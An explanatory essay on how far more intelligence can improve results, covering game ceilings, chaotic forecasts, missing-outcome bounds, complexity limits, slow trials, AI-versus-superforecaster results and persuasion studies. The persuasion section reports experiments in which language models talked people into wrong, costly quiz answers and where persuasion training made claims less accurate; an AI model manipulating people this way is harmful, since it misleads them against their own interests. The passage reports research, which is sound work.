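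Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, but no comparable law sets the minimum computation needed to learn chemistry. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, doesn't provide that minimum either, because its definition allows unlimited computation. Software might learn a billion times as efficiently as the brain, or only ten times.

The gap in compute would be large even if software never learned more efficiently than a person. In that case, GPT-6 Astra's training run would equal nearly 1,000 lifetimes of learning. Another 11 orders of magnitude of hardware would raise this to about 10^14 lifetimes, roughly a thousand for every person who has ever lived. But nobody has had even two lifetimes of learning, so there is no human example of what a second would add.

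## Where more intelligence stops helping

Even a superhumanly intelligent player could only draw at noughts and crosses against a careful child. The game has a low task ceiling, meaning the best result any agent could achieve, however intelligent. The ceiling depends on conditions such as the information and time available, so changing them can raise it. A saturated benchmark doesn't show that performance on the task itself has reached the ceiling.

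In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a result would improve with more intelligence. Economists ask a similar question when they estimate how much a farm's output would rise if it hired one more worker but kept the same land and tractors. If more intelligence would hardly improve a result, something else is limiting it.

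| What sets the ceiling | Example | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of a game | Careful players always draw at noughts and crosses | Playing a different game |
| Errors that grow | Forecasting the weather on a particular day next month | Far more precise measurements |
| Facts that nobody recorded | How patients would have done on another drug | A new experiment |
| The steps a calculation needs | Multiplying two enormous grids of numbers | Faster computers |
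| Slow events | Testing a drug's effects over five years | An earlier sign of whether the drug works |

### Games with a best result

A computer can check every position in noughts and crosses in a moment and confirm that perfect play by both sides gives a draw. Chess has far too many positions to check this way, though most experts expect the same result. The best chess programs have Elo ratings hundreds of points above those of the best people. Yet these programs draw almost every game against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments use openings that favour one side to make wins more likely. The programs may therefore be close to perfect, although two programs with the same weakness might also draw often.

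Handicaps give a better idea of how far people are from perfect play in chess. When computers first overtook the best human players, those players could still win if the computer started one pawn down, according to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an August 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten. Computers can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, so the best human play must be at least that far short of perfect. By the post's estimate, a three-pawn handicap is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

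In chess, AI can lead people by more than top players lead one another, but that lead has a limit. No amount of intelligence is likely to beat a grandmaster when starting with only a king and two pawns. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* makes a similar contrast between chess and multiplication, where computers can do a lifetime of human work in one second and so lead by a vastly larger margin.

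### Errors that double

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements grows until it ruins the forecast. If the error doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for

d × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

days. Suppose a forecaster can accept an error of 5 degrees in temperature, and errors double every two days.

| Starting error | Doublings before it reaches 5 degrees | Useful forecast |
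|---|---|---|
| 0.01 degrees | 9 | 18 days |
| 0.00001 degrees | 19 | 38 days |
| 0.00000001 degrees | 29 | 58 days |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only ten doublings, or 20 days. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes the general point that a longer forecast can require exponentially more measurements. The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than the table suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small disturbances grow much faster than large ones, so each gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the last. He put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at roughly two or three weeks.

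Intelligence can still improve a forecast that hasn't reached this limit, although reasoning alone can't recover the missing decimal places of a temperature. A better model of the atmosphere avoids errors that a poor one adds, and a clever forecaster may know where an extra measurement would be most useful.

The limit also applies to only some questions about the weather. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day in July 2050, but predicting that July will be warmer than January is easy. Control can also be much easier than prediction. Engineers can measure a spacecraft's position during the flight and correct its course before errors grow, so they don't need to calculate its whole path perfectly at launch.

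### Facts that nobody recorded

More data of the same kind doesn't always help either. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, discusses decisions for which some outcomes are missing. When a patient takes a drug, for example, we can't observe how that patient would have done without it.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 similar patients. Doctors gave drug A to 600 of them, and 420 (70%) recovered. They gave drug B to the other 400, and 200 (50%) recovered. The hospital wants to know what share of all 1,000 would recover if everyone took A, but 400 of them never took it. If none of those 400 would have recovered on A, the overall rate would be 42%. If all of them would have, it would be 82%. The same reasoning gives a range of 20% to 80% for B.

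The two ranges overlap, so B could be the better drug even though A has the better record. Doctors may have given A to patients who were already likely to recover. Records of a million patients treated in the same way would not narrow the ranges, because the width of each range is the share of patients who did not take that drug.

The ranges shrink if the hospital makes assumptions about the outcomes it did not see.

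| Assumption about patients who did not take the drug | Recovery if everyone took A | Recovery if everyone took B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42–82% | 20–80% |
| Their rate would be within 15 points of the observed one | 64–76% | 41–59% |
| Their rate would be the same as the observed one | 70% | 50% |

If the second assumption is true, it is already enough to show that A is better. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions but are harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Opinion polls can also be almost useless without assumptions. In one poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about the rest, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

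A good decision-maker can still choose sensibly. With no assumptions, choosing A could lower the hospital's recovery rate by at most 38 percentage points compared with choosing B, which would happen if A's true rate is 42% and B's is 80%. Choosing B could lower it by as much as 62 points compared with choosing A. A hospital that wants to limit its worst possible mistake should therefore choose A. Other reasonable rules exist, and decision theorists have not agreed on which is best.

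Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI of the current kind will be better than people at finding believable assumptions. They point out that published machine-learning methods usually fill gaps by assuming that missing outcomes resemble observed ones. This part of their case is much weaker than the arithmetic, because a language model can reason about a study without making that assumption. It might find the doctors' notes on why each patient got A, or notice that one clinic assigned the drugs almost at random. Dominitz and Manski accept that a different form of AI might one day find a better approach. But even a perfect reasoner would need a new source of information to narrow the range in the first row of the table.

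### A proved limit and a broken one

A problem can also be hard when every fact is available, because calculating the answer takes too many steps. One example is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which makes up much of the work of running a neural network. The method students learn takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Decades of research has lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expect it to reach 2.

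In October 2026 OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower one (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). For grids with a million rows and columns, the exponents imply the following numbers of steps, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|---|
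| The method students learn | 3 | 10^18 |
| Best known before the new work | About 2.37 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| Best possible | 9/4 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| What many researchers had hoped for | 2 | 10^12 |

A superintelligence could not improve on 9/4 any more than it could beat perfect play at noughts and crosses. But it could build faster chips, use shortcuts for grids with a special pattern, or design AI that needs fewer of these multiplications. Constant factors also matter, because a method with a lower exponent can be slower on every grid people use.

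The Exponential Time Hypothesis looked like a similar limit, but nobody had proved it. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis is that any method must take a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Computer scientists had relied on it for more than twenty years to argue that many other problems were hard.

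OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that a computer had checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Its title indicates that the number of steps grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables, n. A hypothetical method that takes 2^√n steps would need about 1,000 steps for 100 variables, while trying every combination could take about 10^30. The real methods may be much slower than that, and there may still be no method that solves 3-SAT quickly in general.

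A proof like the one for matrix multiplication limits every mind that works under its assumptions, but a conjecture like the Exponential Time Hypothesis partly reflects what people have tried and failed to do. Many specialists overestimated the room for improvement in matrix multiplication and underestimated it in 3-SAT. A claim that a task has a ceiling near the human level is therefore stronger when it rests on a proof than when it rests only on a long history of failed attempts.

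### Waiting for the world

Amodei's essay lists the speed of the outside world among the things that limit what intelligence can achieve. For example, a trial of a drug's effects after five years takes at least five years. If a new drug needed two years of thought and eight years of trials, an AI that did the thinking instantly would shorten the project only from ten years to eight.

Better thinking can also change which experiments people run. If one drug candidate in ten works, a company has to test ten on average to find a success. If an AI picked candidates so well that half of them worked, the company would need to test only two. Each trial would take just as long, but the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. Amodei expected AI to find more ways around such obstacles over time. He predicted that powerful AI might fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into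 five to ten years, a speed-up of about ten times. That is still far smaller than the factor by which AI can think faster than people.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower progress because new knowledge about medicine and society requires experiments on people, and societies will limit how fast AI can run them. They cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so self-driving cars took so long because the software learned inefficiently. That is a good argument about driving, but it doesn't address a five-year drug trial, which takes that long because researchers have to wait for the patients' bodies to respond.

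### Whether people are already near the ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance limits how well anyone can do many tasks, and that people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at two of these tasks, persuading people to act against their own interests and forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the human forecasters work in teams with simple software.

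Aldous (2019) gives a formula that shows how chance limits forecasting. If an event has a true probability of p and a forecaster predicts q, the forecaster's average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

A forecaster's average squared error is the sum of a part due to the event's randomness, which is the same for everyone, and a part that depends on skill. If the true probability is 70% and the forecaster says 60%, the average squared error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and still score 0.21, so the forecaster who is ten points off is within 5% of the best possible score.

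But the "true" probability depends on what a forecaster could know. An election might look like a 70% chance from public polls and a 95% chance to someone who understood why certain voters don't answer them. The first part of the formula would then be about 0.05 instead of 0.21. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim holds only if people have already learned nearly everything useful from the available information, and the formula can't show whether they have.

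#### The latest forecasting results

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and the other half are about measurements such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above them on the questions from prediction platforms. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026.

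A serious weakness of the comparison is that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the people and the newer systems answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI is being compared with human performance at a single point in time, though Good Judgment sells superforecasting and has an interest in the result. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that 39 superforecasters made the forecasts and that only 57 of their questions from prediction platforms have been settled.

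Forecasters on ForecastBench could also see a recent market price for each of those questions, so a system could do quite well by copying it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could beat it. Their average squared errors were similar, at 0.022 and 0.017 below the market's respectively.

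Metaculus ran a fairer test because its professional forecasters and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team of AI systems against a team of professionals, where zero means a tie:

| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
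| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system was in first place in a separate public contest, the Summer Metaculus Cup, on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. He is less sure how well it does on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

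Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has roughly held so far, since AI has matched trained people without clearly surpassing them. But AI would also match them at some point on its way to far surpassing them. Two seasons are too few to show a plateau, though the last two in the table look a little like one. Results over the next year or two will be a much better test.

Some evidence already suggests that the best existing forecasts could be improved. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater's AI laboratory, describes a system that did worse than busy prediction markets. But combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so the market price cannot have been the best possible forecast.

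#### How much better a forecaster could be

Astral Codex Ten tries to estimate how far AI could surpass people at forecasting, using a scale on which an average person scores about 0, professional forecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improved on the best team by as much as prediction markets improve on simple statistics, it would score 56. If its lead were similar to that of computers over people in chess, it would score about 85.

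These scores correspond to modest changes in probability. Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 50% chance and the event later happens. On average, an AI that scored 56 would have given it a 54% chance, and one that scored 85 would have given it 62%. The blog's author calls some of the arithmetic rough guesswork, so the figures are illustrative, but they show that an AI could be well ahead of every human forecaster and still be uncertain about most of what people ask it.

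American football is weak evidence for a low ceiling, because leagues design sport to be unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch if the result were obvious. One argument for a low ceiling relies on a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on football games. On Metaculus, professional forecasters remove about three times as much uncertainty, relative to guessing, as the markets did for football.

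The AI Futures Project accepts that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be but sees no reason for that limit to be at the human level. Professional pundits might have seemed to be at the limit in 1980, and individual superforecasters in 2010, but teams with better methods later outperformed both. This is a good reason to doubt that people reached the limit just as AI caught up with them. It doesn't show how much higher the limit is, and the group concedes that forecasting may not have much room left to improve.

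### What the persuasion experiments found

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In a 2025 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it about 46% of the time with the AI and 35% with a human. Wrong answers cost them money, so they were persuaded against their own interests, though only small sums were at stake.

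Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) arranged short online debates among 900 people, some of whom faced OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of another person. When GPT-4 knew its opponent's age, politics and similar details, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those details, it had no clear advantage.

Both experiments compared AI mostly with ordinary members of the public, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people. An experienced salesperson or fraudster might have done better than either group. However, both experiments used models that are now old. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that events have falsified the predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will. This is plausible for persuasion, but a test against skilled professionals would provide much better evidence.

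Experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the limit on AI persuasion depends on its form. One experiment tested single political messages from 24 language models on about 26,000 people. Increasing model size brought sharply diminishing returns, and the best models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. In later experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Short written messages may be near their limit, but the ordinary chatbots of 2025 were clearly not near the limit for conversation. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

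### Small advantages and new tasks

A low ceiling on each decision can still allow a large advantage over many decisions. Suppose a trader wins 54% of bets in which each side stakes the same amount, and always bets 8% of their money. After 1,000 independent bets they will typically have won 540 and lost 460, which multiplies their money by

1.08^540 × 0.92^460 ≈ 25.

Someone who wins half the time has no profitable bet to make. A more accurate bettor ends up 25 times richer, although neither can predict any single result with much confidence.

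Real advantages rarely compound so reliably. Other traders would change their prices or stop betting, and a mistaken belief about the economy could make many bets fail together. A government also can't repeat a decision about war 1,000 times. But a large company makes many fairly separate decisions about prices, hiring and stock, and an AI that made each of them slightly better could gain a substantial lead. Astral Codex Ten adds that a better forecaster would probably also be better at noticing which questions to ask, such as asking whether a new disease might spread when nobody had yet thought to bet on it.

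A ceiling on one task also doesn't limit the invention of new ones. In the early 1790s, even the best doctor could do little for a patient with smallpox. In 1796 Edward Jenner tested whether infection with cowpox, a much milder disease, protected people from smallpox. It did, and vaccination eventually eliminated smallpox without anyone finding a reliable cure. An estimate of medicine's potential based on how well doctors could nurse smallpox patients would have left out vaccination.

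New tasks have limits too, because chaotic systems, missing data and slow experiments would still constrain a more capable mind. But nobody can list the tasks such a mind would think of, so adding up the room for improvement on everything people do now would leave out an unknown part of what it could achieve.
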